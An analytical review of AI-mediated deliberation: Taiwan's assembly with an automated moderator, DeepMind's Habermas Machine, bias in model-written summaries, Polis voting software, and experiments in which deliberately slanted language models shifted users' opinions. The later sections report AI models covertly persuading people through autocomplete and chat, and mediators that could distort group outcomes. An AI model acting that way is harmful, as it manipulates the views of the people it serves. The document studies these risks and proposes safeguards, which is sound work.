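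The burden on participants was fairly light. They had to read a briefing, fill in two surveys and attend one afternoon, which included two hours of scheduled discussion in rooms and a session with the experts. The ministry reports results for 17 options, so each had about seven minutes of scheduled discussion time. Stanford's records show 582 hours spent in rooms, or about an hour and a quarter per person assigned to one. These records may be incomplete, because they list 60 rooms across the two sessions, while 44 groups meeting twice would have needed 88.

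### Who turned the discussions into recommendations

Survey participants rated fixed options, so no language model could have altered the percentages. But the ministry also published recommendations from the discussions and a list of ten concerns drawn from the groups' questions. If a model wrote these, it had an influence on the published results that the automated moderator did not have in the discussions.

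Tang has given conflicting accounts of this step. In May 2024, about seven weeks after the assembly, Tang told the British consultants that officials had drafted an anti-fraud bill by "old-fashioned reading" of the discussions. Tang added that the ministry had not drafted the bill with Talk to the City, the language-model tool that Recursive Public had also used, and called the tool "experimental", according to archive.tw.

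*Communal AI for a Plural World* (Tang, 2025) describes a much larger role for AI. In this account, language models began combining the rooms' ideas after about an hour of discussion, experts then assessed the package, and participants voted on it at the end of the day. On a personal website, Tang attributes the work to a "Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine", which is TAIDE's full name.

The first account is more believable about the bill, because it dates from soon after the event and Tang, who is enthusiastic about these tools, had little reason to play down their use. But it doesn't rule out a same-day summary by TAIDE, because Tang was denying the use of a different tool for a different purpose. The vote on a combined package is harder to believe, because both the ministry and Liu describe a discussion, a session with experts and a survey, and neither mentions such a vote.

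If TAIDE summarized the discussions after the final survey, the summary could have distorted what officials learned from them, but not participants' answers. If participants saw a summary before the survey, it could also have changed their minds. The ministry could resolve this uncertainty by publishing any summary, along with the time it was written and the room transcripts it was based on.

Accounts of the assembly also differ on what it concluded. The first row below comes from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*.

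| Account | Main conclusions attributed to the assembly |
|---|---|
| Ministry's announcement, 2024 | Involve the public in making AI rules; have platforms identify or verify doubtful content; make it easier to choose trustworthy platforms |
| Tang to AI companies, April 2024 | Label AI content and cite sources; suspend accounts that persistently deceive; add watermarks or signatures |
| Tang, November 2025 | Label unsigned advertisements as probable scams; make platforms liable for victims' losses; slow connections to platforms that ignore the rules |

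Tang's April list closely matches options in the survey, all of which had at least 86 per cent support. The measures in the last row don't appear in the survey results. They may have come from the rooms, because the ten concerns included how to enforce penalties against foreign companies and whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules. But the ministry did not publish how many participants supported them.

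### What happened to people's opinions

Tang often says that more than 85 per cent of the assembly agreed with the final proposals and that the rest could live with them. The survey produced several figures of about 85 per cent, but each was for an individual option, and the survey had no question about whether people could live with an option they opposed. Participants rated each option from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted 6 or more as agreement. The "before" figures in the table are calculated from the published results and changes.

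| Option | Agreed before | Agreed after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI content | About 86% | About 89% | +2.6 |
| Government should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for it | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Government should impose substantial fines on platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
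| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The consensus therefore existed before deliberation and weakened slightly during it. The ministry reports the change in the percentage agreeing for 15 options, 14 of which lost support. It interprets this as people becoming more cautious. That may be so, but when nine in ten people agree at the start, support has much more room to fall than to rise. Unlike Meta's forums, Taiwan's assembly had no control group to show how far opinions would have changed without discussion.

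The second and third rows also show that an 85 per cent majority can mean little. At least 71 per cent of participants must have agreed with both statements, although the government and the platforms can't both have *primary* responsibility. For the first topic, participants were asked to weigh self-regulation against government supervision, but they could support both in the survey. The ministry's summary and Liu's both highlight the 85 per cent who wanted platforms to take responsibility, though a reader could as easily cite the 86 per cent who wanted the government to do so.

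The fall in support for disclosing algorithms is too large to dismiss as drift. People may have learned that disclosure helps scammers evade detection, or the briefing or the experts may have given them a one-sided argument. The ministry doesn't explain the fall. This change suited the platforms more than any other, so it deserved a closer look, starting with what people had said about disclosure in the deliberation rooms.

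Trust in the ministry also rose by about 9 points, to 68 per cent, which was convenient for the ministry as organiser. Tang said it had measured trust partly to find out whether people would accept its holding more power over platforms. But participants may have been impressed by a well-run event, which they rated 8 out of 10. A ministry that wants more power shouldn't rely on a survey taken at the end of its own event. Asking the same people again a few months later would have been a cheap check.

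Still, the university and the ministry deserve credit for publishing these figures in detail, including the unflattering ones. Publication was one of the assembly's most useful safeguards because it lets readers check the minister's claims.

### From the assembly to the law

Tang told the British consultants that three of the assembly's suggestions had gone into the anti-fraud bill, then before parliament. The ministry wrote more cautiously that the opinions of the public and the AI companies "correspond to" the draft. The bill would ban fraudulent content in online advertisements and require advertisements to disclose when they showed a person's likeness made with deepfake technology or AI. By Tang's account, two resulting laws passed in May and July 2024.

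Parliament might well have passed the laws without the assembly. Tang said that legislators already understood the problem because scammers were impersonating them, and later that nobody in parliament wanted to look "pro-fraud". The assembly may have sped up the bill or given the ministry confidence to ask for more. Tang also reports that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent by 2025. If that figure is right, it is evidence that the laws worked, but not that the assembly contributed to them.

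The assembly came closest to setting values for AI through the Ministry of Digital Affairs' AI Evaluation Center, which tests language models. Tang told Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI that some of the center's tests needed society's input, for example on what "integrity" means, and that assemblies would supply it. About 88 per cent of participants supported adding criteria for information integrity. Meta and OpenAI preliminarily agreed with ministry officials to submit their models, but the ministry's report on the assembly lists no test that changed as a result.

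At the same meeting, Meta's representative pointed out that people in its 2023 forum had shared the Taiwanese participants' concerns and favoured similar solutions, such as labelling and citing sources. The representative suggested that these views might be universal among democracies. However, the agreement is less surprising because the two events were not fully independent. Both used Stanford's method, and at least one Taiwanese recommendation, that AI should rely mainly on peer-reviewed science or mainstream news, closely resembles a proposal in Meta's survey, which suggests that participants were given some similar options.

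The ministry planned to hold assemblies at least twice a year. Tang says it has since held one on the public sector's use of AI and now holds one for every category of AI risk, consulting the people the systems could harm.

### The price of a comparison

Tang said the ministry could use the Stanford platform for "a couple thousand US dollars". At $2,000, that would be about $4.50 per participant, excluding the text messages, the university's work, and the experts' and officials' time. The total cost is unknown because the published accounts don't give the value of the university's contract or of any payment to participants.

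The platform made a large event much easier to organise. The 2023 workshops had two facilitators for every eight other people, and at that ratio the 2024 assembly would have needed about 110 facilitators. For a deliberative poll, one per group would have been enough, or 44 in total. At $50 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for Meta's forum, 44 facilitators working for two hours would have cost $4,400, plus recruitment and training.

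The assembly shows that a government can hold a discussion like this in an afternoon and that participants mostly liked it. Because every group had the same automated moderator, the results can't establish whether people would have reached the same opinions with a human one. The Finnish experiment on the same platform suggests that they would have, but it covered different topics in a different country.

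Taiwan could have tested this during the event by giving a random half of the groups a human moderator. Paying 22 moderators for two hours would have cost about $2,200, roughly as much as the platform. With about 220 people in each half, the comparison would have been too small to detect differences of a few points, but probably large enough to show whether groups with human moderators also turned against disclosing algorithms.

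## The Habermas Machine: controlled experiments with an AI that drafts

Google DeepMind's experiments compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators, a comparison that Taiwan's assembly lacked. Tessler and colleagues, who published the results in *Science*, also compared the machine with simpler versions of itself and with no mediator. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

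The participants discussed British public policy and not AI, but the experiments tested for both distortion and persuasion.

### From private opinions to a group statement

A group usually has five members, who never meet or talk. Each has five minutes to write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A drafting model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements. A reward model then predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Tessler and colleagues call this a simulated election because no participant has voted yet.

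The machine normally runs four of these elections, according to *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer that draws on the paper's supplementary materials. Participants rate and rank the four winners, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite from these real rankings. Each participant then writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

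Participants therefore make the final choice, but only from four drafts. The machine writes 64 and uses predicted votes to eliminate the other 60 before anyone sees them.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, with extra training on earlier participants' ratings. The drafting model learned from those of its own statements that people had rated highly for quality. The reward model learned from people's rankings. It gives each statement a score for each person, and if *d* is statement A's score minus statement B's, then

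P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A gap of 1 means a 73 per cent chance that the person prefers A, and a gap of 0.1 means a 52 per cent chance. The simulated election ranks A above B in both cases, so the 52 per cent prediction has the same effect as the 73 per cent one.

The language model Chinchilla also wrote 10,000 candidate questions from 175 examples by the researchers, who kept about 5,500 after checking for safety, clarity and the potential to prompt varied discussion. The same family of models proposed the questions, drafted the answers and predicted the votes.

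### An election with three people and one error

In this invented example, three people discuss lowering the voting age to 16, and the drafting model has written three statements. Statement A would lower the age for all elections. Statement B would lower it for local elections first. Statement C would keep it at 18 and teach more politics in schools.

| Person | True ranking | Predicted ranking |
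|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Ben | B, C, A | C, B, A |
| Cleo | C, B, A | C, B, A |

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs. On the true rankings, Ben and Cleo prefer B to A, and Ana and Ben prefer B to C. B wins because it beats both other statements by two votes to one.

The reward model has swapped Ben's top two choices. On the predicted rankings, C beats B by two votes to one and also beats A, so C wins. This error changes the group's choice from lowering the voting age for local elections to leaving it unchanged.

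(Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest win.)

Participants' own rankings can correct the error if B wins one of the other simulated elections and so reaches the short list. If B had an independent 30 per cent chance of losing each election, it would lose all four less than 1 per cent of the time. But the reward model receives the same paragraph from Ben every time. If something in his wording causes an error, that error may affect all four elections and keep B off the short list, so participants would have no chance to rank it.

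*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, acknowledges that a reward model may be less accurate for some people than others, such as those who write in non-standard English. It suggests showing people the predictions so that they can correct them. Reading all 16 candidate statements, roughly 2,000 words, would be a burden, but each person could check just their predicted favourites. The paper also suggests counting methods that allow for the model's uncertainty, so that nearly even predictions would not count as full votes.

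The team chose the Schulze method partly because near-identical statements don't split the vote, which is useful when one model writes all the candidates. Chooi and colleagues think this is the wrong property for finding common ground. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins. The minority could block it under the veto test that Chooi and colleagues propose. Using participants' real rankings doesn't solve this problem, because the machine counts them with the same majority-based rule.

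### Five experiments

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 in 75 groups | An AI statement and one written by a person | Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time |
| Main cohorts | 1,692 in 349 groups | Full and simpler versions of the machine; original and revised statements | 64% to 68% preferred the revised statement |
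| Critique exclusion | 245 in 50 groups | Statements that used the critiques and statements that ignored them | Groups ranked those that used the critiques higher |
| Opinion exposure | 372 in 75 groups | Reading one another's opinions, with no group statement | Agreement within groups did not change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200, representative of the UK | Opinions before and after using the machine | Agreement within groups rose |

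These experiments and a panel of 155 outside raters account for about 3,100 people, so the published total of 5,734 participants apparently includes those who supplied training data. The team registered its sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

In the main cohorts, some statements came from versions of the machine that had no simulated election, so the drafting model's text went straight to participants. The team's 2026 paper reports that the election contributed more than any other part of the system to statements that groups endorsed highly. The machine's success therefore comes more from picking drafts by predicted approval than from writing good ones, which makes errors like the one about Ben more important.

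### The comparison with human mediators

One randomly chosen member of each six-person group acted as mediator and wrote statements for the other five. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI's, but groups preferred the AI's statements more often. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and people tended to favour longer statements. But participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the team adjusted for length.

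A drafting model would have failed this test if its statements had been much less acceptable than an ordinary person's. The human mediators came from the same pool as the participants, so the test doesn't show how the machine compares with a professional. This version also left out the critique stage, so it compared only first drafts.

A preference for a statement also doesn't show that the statement is faithful. The outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than an amateur's. They found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The AI's advantage therefore seems to lie mostly in its writing.

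Some of the approval may also have come from misplaced trust. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (Cohen and Kugelberg, 2025), a letter to *Science*, argues that people's trust in the system may rest on misunderstanding its design choices, such as the ranking method. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, warns in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, that people who think of AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically. The Google DeepMind team's 2026 paper raises the opposite worry, that people distrust algorithms even when they perform well. Telling half the groups that a person had written the same statements would show which effect is stronger, without asking more of participants.

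### What critiques can catch

People might prefer a revised statement because they have put more work into the process by then. The critique-exclusion experiment controlled for this by having everyone write critiques, then rank some statements that took them into account and some that didn't. The statements that used the critiques ranked higher, so the critiques had improved the text, at least in the participants' eyes.

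Critiques are a good safeguard against errors that people can see, such as a missing condition or a claim they reject, but a weaker one against a plausible idea that came from the machine. In a session on compulsory voting described by the explainer, the winning first statement proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout. This was a sensible compromise that a human mediator might also have offered, but participants couldn't tell that none of them had suggested it. Collective Dialogues matched each of GPT-4's clauses with the participant's answer that best supported it. A similar check would let the Habermas Machine mark sentences that no participant's opinion supports.

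Participants also can't criticise drafts they never see. The team concedes in its 2026 paper that the original system did nothing to ensure a diverse set of candidate drafts beyond barring exact duplicates. Ideally, it says, the set would reflect the group's range of opinions in proportion.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) argues that letting a model draft the statements can give it control of the agenda, even if the vote that follows is fair. The paper proposes building fairness into the drafting. A language model represents each participant, and the system builds the statement a word or part of a word at a time, searching for wording that suits the least satisfied participant. The resulting statements served the least satisfied participant better than those from a version of the Habermas Machine. But models also scored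 the statements, so a model that got a participant's views wrong would misjudge both methods.

A simpler remedy would be to add one human-written statement to every short list. This would take somebody a few minutes and give people an alternative that the drafting model didn't control. In the human-mediator experiment, participants chose the human-written statement 44 per cent of the time.

### Open data and the charge of agreeable text

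The reward model learns which statements people rank highly, so the machine may favour the statements that are easiest to approve. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a deeper version of this objection by Volpe. Volpe argues that, for Habermas, consensus is a precondition of the right kind of discussion and not its goal, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against deliberation.

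Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement rather than express a single view, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process. In training the model, they also gave some weight to argument quality, which participants rated separately from their agreement.

The team published its questions and the participants' feedback, so outsiders can test the objection. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested it with respect to vagueness in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. One of them, Michiel Bakker, was also a lead author of the *Science* paper. They treat a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it allows in particular cases. If a share *x* of raters think it allows a given case, the disagreement score for that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36 and unanimity scores 0.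 A statement's ambiguity is its average score over many cases.

Dong and colleagues applied this measure to about 70 of the machine's statements on each of eight topics, using only groups that initially disagreed. The more ambiguous statements got noticeably fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more neutral or "slightly agree" ones, but the share of people who disagreed changed little. Training a reward model on people's rankings would therefore be unlikely to make it score ambiguous statements higher.

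This is encouraging, but language models wrote the cases and simulated the raters. In a separate test on 20 university speech policies, the simulated scores correlated moderately (0.48) with scores from real people. Dong and colleagues did not run this check on the Habermas Machine's statements. A statement can also be clear but say very little, such as "The voting age should be at least ten," which almost nobody would object to.

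The developers expect blandness to be a bigger problem in large groups. They warn in a 2026 paper that optimising for endorsement at that scale might produce short statements with little substance. As a remedy, they suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. But in the last step the machine would work from its summaries of its own summaries, so an error that a table missed could reach the final statement.

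*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also draws on open data, turning opinion texts from a 2023 UK experiment into 6,020 prompts to study how vulnerable this kind of drafting is to manipulation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine is built on the assumption that people are sincere, and call for more research on detecting those who aren't. Published feedback is a limited safeguard because people could rate only the statements they saw, so it can't show how they would have judged the drafts eliminated by predicted votes.

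### Did the machine change people's minds?

The team measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. In the main cohorts, agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person switching to the larger side in one of every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

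Agreement didn't change in the opinion-exposure groups, so reading other people's opinions doesn't explain the rise. This control is sharper than the one in Meta's forums because these participants still saw one another's views. But people who used the machine also wrote critiques and judged group statements, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

It may not matter much whether the mediator is an AI. In the human-mediator experiment, opinions also converged in rounds where the person's statement beat the AI's. This analysis was exploratory and covered only the rounds in which the human mediators did best, but it suggests that a well-liked group statement brings people's opinions closer together whoever wrote it.

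At the end of two-thirds of the discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. If a developer then asked them what they thought, many might sincerely repeat the machine's words.

The virtual citizens' assembly provides more detailed evidence about persuasion. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. There was some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of those questions.

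| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence of a shift in opinion is strong for prisons and asylum. The other three shifts are more marginal, and with nine questions, some could be due to chance. Opinions on Brexit did not move. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an account of a talk by Tessler and Bakker, reports Tessler's view that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

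Groups that never met might move in the same direction because they found the same arguments convincing, or because bias in the same model influenced all of them. To tell these apart, the team tested whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side of their own median opinion were more likely to move towards agreement. They used a separate language model to score each text on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the proposal. The relationship was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts.

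That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The estimated slope was 0.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.26. If the effect is linear, a group whose statements all leaned towards "agree" could have had up to 13 per cent more of its members move that way than a group with an even mix. The largest shift in the table is 15 points. The data are compatible with biased statements having no effect or having one large enough to account for most of the shifts.

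The test would also miss a lean that was the same in every group, because it compares groups whose statements leaned by different amounts. A statement's place on the line also shows only part of its influence. When the team placed participants' own opinions on the line, their positions accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly participants said they agreed. A statement could be in the middle and still present only one side's best argument. A firmer test would deliberately give some groups slanted statements and measure how far their opinions moved.

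### How much weight the minority gets

The team used the same line to check whether the machine favoured the majority. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the original statements. In the revised statements their weight rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than their share of the group.

Tessler and colleagues explain that the original statement tends to appeal to the majority, so the minority writes critiques and the revision moves towards the minority's view. They take the group's preference for revised statements as a sign that the machine was finding common ground, not just favouring the other side. This is reasonable, since a majority that felt shortchanged would probably have kept the original. For a developer, however, the extra weight given to the minority means that critiques change whose views count,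 as well as correcting errors.

Unlike the group statements, people's opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. A developer who collected the group statements would therefore give dissenters more influence than one who surveyed the same people afterwards.

This analysis can detect a machine that routinely ignores minorities. But as Chooi and colleagues point out, the result holds only on average. If the minority had twice its fair weight in half the groups and none in the rest, its average weight would still be fair.

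Equal weight may not be the right standard. *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh's response to the *Science* paper, objects that some people have more at stake than others. In a discussion of the minimum wage, the machine gives someone who earns it the same vote as someone whose income doesn't depend on it. According to the 2026 paper, organisers could change the counting rule to give a minority more weight, but they would then have to decide who deserves it.

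### Participants who never talk to each other

Sætra argues that the procedure shouldn't count as deliberation, because participants interact only with the machine. The experiments measured whether they agreed with a statement, but not whether they came to trust or respect each other. According to the GovLab, Tessler accepted that the approach is "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with ordinary discussion. Tessler and colleagues also see advantages in privacy, since people may be more honest when nobody in the group can judge them. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

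Keeping people apart also gives the machine more power to distort their views. In a conversation, someone whose argument the chairperson leaves out can repeat it to everyone else. Users of the Habermas Machine learn about each other's views only through its statements, so an argument missing from every statement never reaches the rest of the group. Showing people the original opinions beside the group statement would largely fix this. The average opinion is 65 words, so the other four would take a minute or two to read. People would give up some privacy, but the opinions could stay anonymous.

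### Time, writing and pay

The paper says participants earned more than the living wage but doesn't give the rate. The pay estimates in the table are based on an assumed £11 an hour.

| Cost | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | About 15 minutes per person | Published |
| Writing per question | An opinion averaging 65 words, plus a critique | Published |
| Time to draft a statement | Seconds for the AI, several minutes for a person | Published |
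| Human mediator's bonus | Up to about half of base pay | Published |
| People who supplied training data | 2,473 or 2,110 | Published, but the team's two papers differ |
| Participants' pay for the virtual assembly | About £6,600 | Derived |
| Participants' pay for the training data | About £23,000 to £27,000 | Derived |
| Computing, staff and recruitment | Unknown | Missing |

The AI saves participants' time as well as the mediator's, because participants have to wait for the draft. If a person took five minutes to write it, five participants would wait a combined 25 minutes, so the AI would save about half an hour of people's time per statement. But it doesn't shorten the 75 minutes the five participants spend on each question. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes giving participants AI representatives, likewise says that AI mediators in general still require people to read, write and come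 back as the discussion develops.

Most of the participants' time goes to the safeguards. Writing an opinion takes about five minutes per question, and ranking and critique take up much of the other ten. An organiser short of time would be tempted to cut those steps first, because the machine can produce a statement without them. Nobody in the group would then have approved the statement, and its only support would be the machine's predictions of how they would vote.

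By these estimates, the training data cost several times as much as the assembly, but it improved accuracy somewhat. The small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model with no special training for the task. That comparison dates from 2024, and current models may need much less special training. An organiser could test this by asking one group to rank all 16 candidates and comparing their rankings with a newer model's predictions. The ranking would take each person perhaps a quarter of an hour.

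## Outside experiments on how far an AI mediator can shift a result

Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine for bias, but did not deliberately slant it to see how far people's opinions would shift. The other programmes rarely measured what a different mediator would have done. Outside experiments have since tried this with summaries, writing assistants and discussion leaders. Few of their tasks resemble a value-setting pilot, so the experiments are better evidence of what a mediator can do than of what any pilot's mediator did.

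In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (June 2023), Small, Vendrov and colleagues from the Polis team and Anthropic tried using Claude to help run Polis conversations and summarise the results. They saw immense promise in the summaries, but found that the limit on how much text Claude could read at once significantly affected their quality. Later researchers cite the paper for its warning that a summary may over-represent the majority and neglect minorities.

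### Summaries and minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests that warning with 18 models. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small judge model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by all 18 models.

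The judge's scores run from 0 to 1, but ratings from 1 to 5 take up only the middle half of that range, so one rating point is worth 0.125. GPT-5 mini had the highest average, 0.622 (about 4.0 out of 5), and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest, 0.550 (about 3.4). The top five models were within about a tenth of a rating point of one another.

The team collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions to see whose views the summaries underrepresented. It also asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08, or nearly two-thirds of a rating point, on tariffs, and was about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The team also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When it picked opinions at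 random, the gap was 0.002 at most, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the result.

Holding a minority view can therefore matter more than which of the leading models writes the summary. An organiser who runs the same opinions through a second model to detect bias could miss it, because the two summaries will agree if both models underrepresent the same people.

A lower score for minorities can still be fair. A summary that gives a tenth of its space to a view held by a tenth of the people will probably satisfy them less than it satisfies the majority. The judge may also be worse at recognising unusual opinions. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own ratings, which is modest, though higher than the best general-purpose model's 0.20 or so. The 4,500 human raters had written down their opinions, so the team could check the judge by comparing the ratings from people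 with common and uncommon views.

Newer models can read 1,000 opinions at once, which partly overcomes the limit that Small and colleagues met in 2023. But the quality of the summaries stopped improving at about 100 opinions. An organiser with 1,000 responses might do better to summarise them in batches, although each extra layer of summaries could lose a minority view.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises a different concern, that a model summarising a debate may neglect speakers because of when they spoke. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among its findings, but its detailed analysis reports that the order of opinions had no meaningful effect. Order may matter more in a debate, where speeches respond to earlier ones, than among separate survey answers.

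These results also seem to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that its Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their proportional weight on average, but that system summarised about five opinions at a time and let people object to the draft. A minority view is easier to lose when there are hundreds of opinions and no critiques. The summary experiments therefore support having people vote on one another's statements or, if a model must summarise, letting them criticise the draft. The exact gaps may not carry over to the pilots, which mostly used older models and asked narrower questions.

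### What voting leaves to the software

Selecting statements by vote keeps participants' own wording, but the voting software still has some influence. In *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), Gelauff, who helped develop the platform used in Meta's forums, analysed 119 Polis conversations containing about 6.5 million votes. The study is observational, so it can show how Polis treated statements but not what participants would have concluded with different software.

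Polis chooses which statement each person sees next. From 2018 until a software error in March 2025, its formula gave higher priority to statements that earlier voters had agreed with. Other things being equal, a statement with *A* "Agree" votes out of *S* had a priority proportional to the square of (*A* + 1)/(*S* + 2). If two statements had ten votes each and no passes, one with eight "Agree" votes was nine times as likely to be shown next as one with two.

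If a few early voters happen to dislike a statement or pass on it, few later participants will therefore see it, and its score will rest on a small and perhaps unrepresentative sample. Anthropic's vote took place while this formula was in use, so the formula probably affected which of the 275 statements got the most votes, unless the team had changed it.

The number of opinion groups is also less certain than it looks. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes and got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations. Under group-aware consensus, the bridging measure Anthropic's team used, a statement with 86 per cent support in each of two groups scores 0.74, while one with the same support in each of three groups scores 0.64. The ranking would stay the same if every score fell in proportion, but it could change if a third group rejected statements that the other two liked.

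The evidence on seed statements is more reassuring. Organisers typically wrote 23 of them, close to Anthropic's 21. People disagreed with seeds in 29 per cent of votes, compared with 17 per cent for statements by other participants. Organisers may have written deliberately provocative seeds, but neither these participants nor Anthropic's simply deferred to the seeds they were shown.

Voting on statements also doesn't guarantee that people will feel well represented. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample judged different summaries and felt better represented by one that used a social choice algorithm than by the one from Polis. So although voting is a good safeguard against a model rewriting what people said, organisers still have to choose a good rule for counting the votes.

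Gelauff's study is also good evidence for open data as a safeguard, because anyone with the published votes could have found the same problems. But outsiders can't reproduce the groups that Polis reported from the votes alone. The software updates its groups repeatedly during a conversation, starting each time from the previous result, and the export records only their state at the time of download. Organisers who want outsiders to check their results should save the intermediate states too.

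### Writing and talking with a slanted model

A model can change the opinions people hold during a conversation or a writing task. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions they reported in a later survey.

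Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. As they typed, one group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. Afterwards, their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help.

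About 30 per cent of the participants who wrote with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions still shifted. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. So the influence came partly from writing alongside the model, not just from learning new arguments.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. In 19 interviews, people watched replays of their own AI-assisted writing sessions and described what they had been thinking. They had shifted from searching their memories for ideas to judging and developing the ideas the model offered. The sample is too small to show how common this shift is, but the shift fits the finding that even rejected suggestions matter. Someone who spends a minute deciding why a suggestion is wrong is still thinking about the model's topic instead of their own.

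In a second experiment, Williams-Ceci's team tested whether warning people about the AI's bias reduced the shift in their opinions. The team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people, who weeks later wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. The team warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. Most of the people who saw biased suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced.

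Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a much better result from a warning. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans chatted with a model instructed to change their minds. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen political topics. Some people first read a short notice saying that developers or users can prompt a model to persuade, and that it may present only one side. The notice reduced the change in their opinions by about 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the model would argue for had no detectable further effect.

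The true reduction may be less than half. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, and the warning reduced this by about 2 points, or roughly a quarter. The two averaging methods weight topics differently, so neither figure is exact. But the warning reduced persuasion under both methods, and it takes only seconds to read.

The difference in design probably explains much of the conflict between the findings on warnings. Orchinik and Rand's models usually argued against the participant's own position, so a warned participant knew which claims to distrust and could argue back. In the autocomplete experiments, the model suggested ideas in the middle of people's own sentences, so they had no opponent to resist. The autocomplete experiment with warnings was also smaller and spread over four topics, so it could have missed a modest benefit from warning people.

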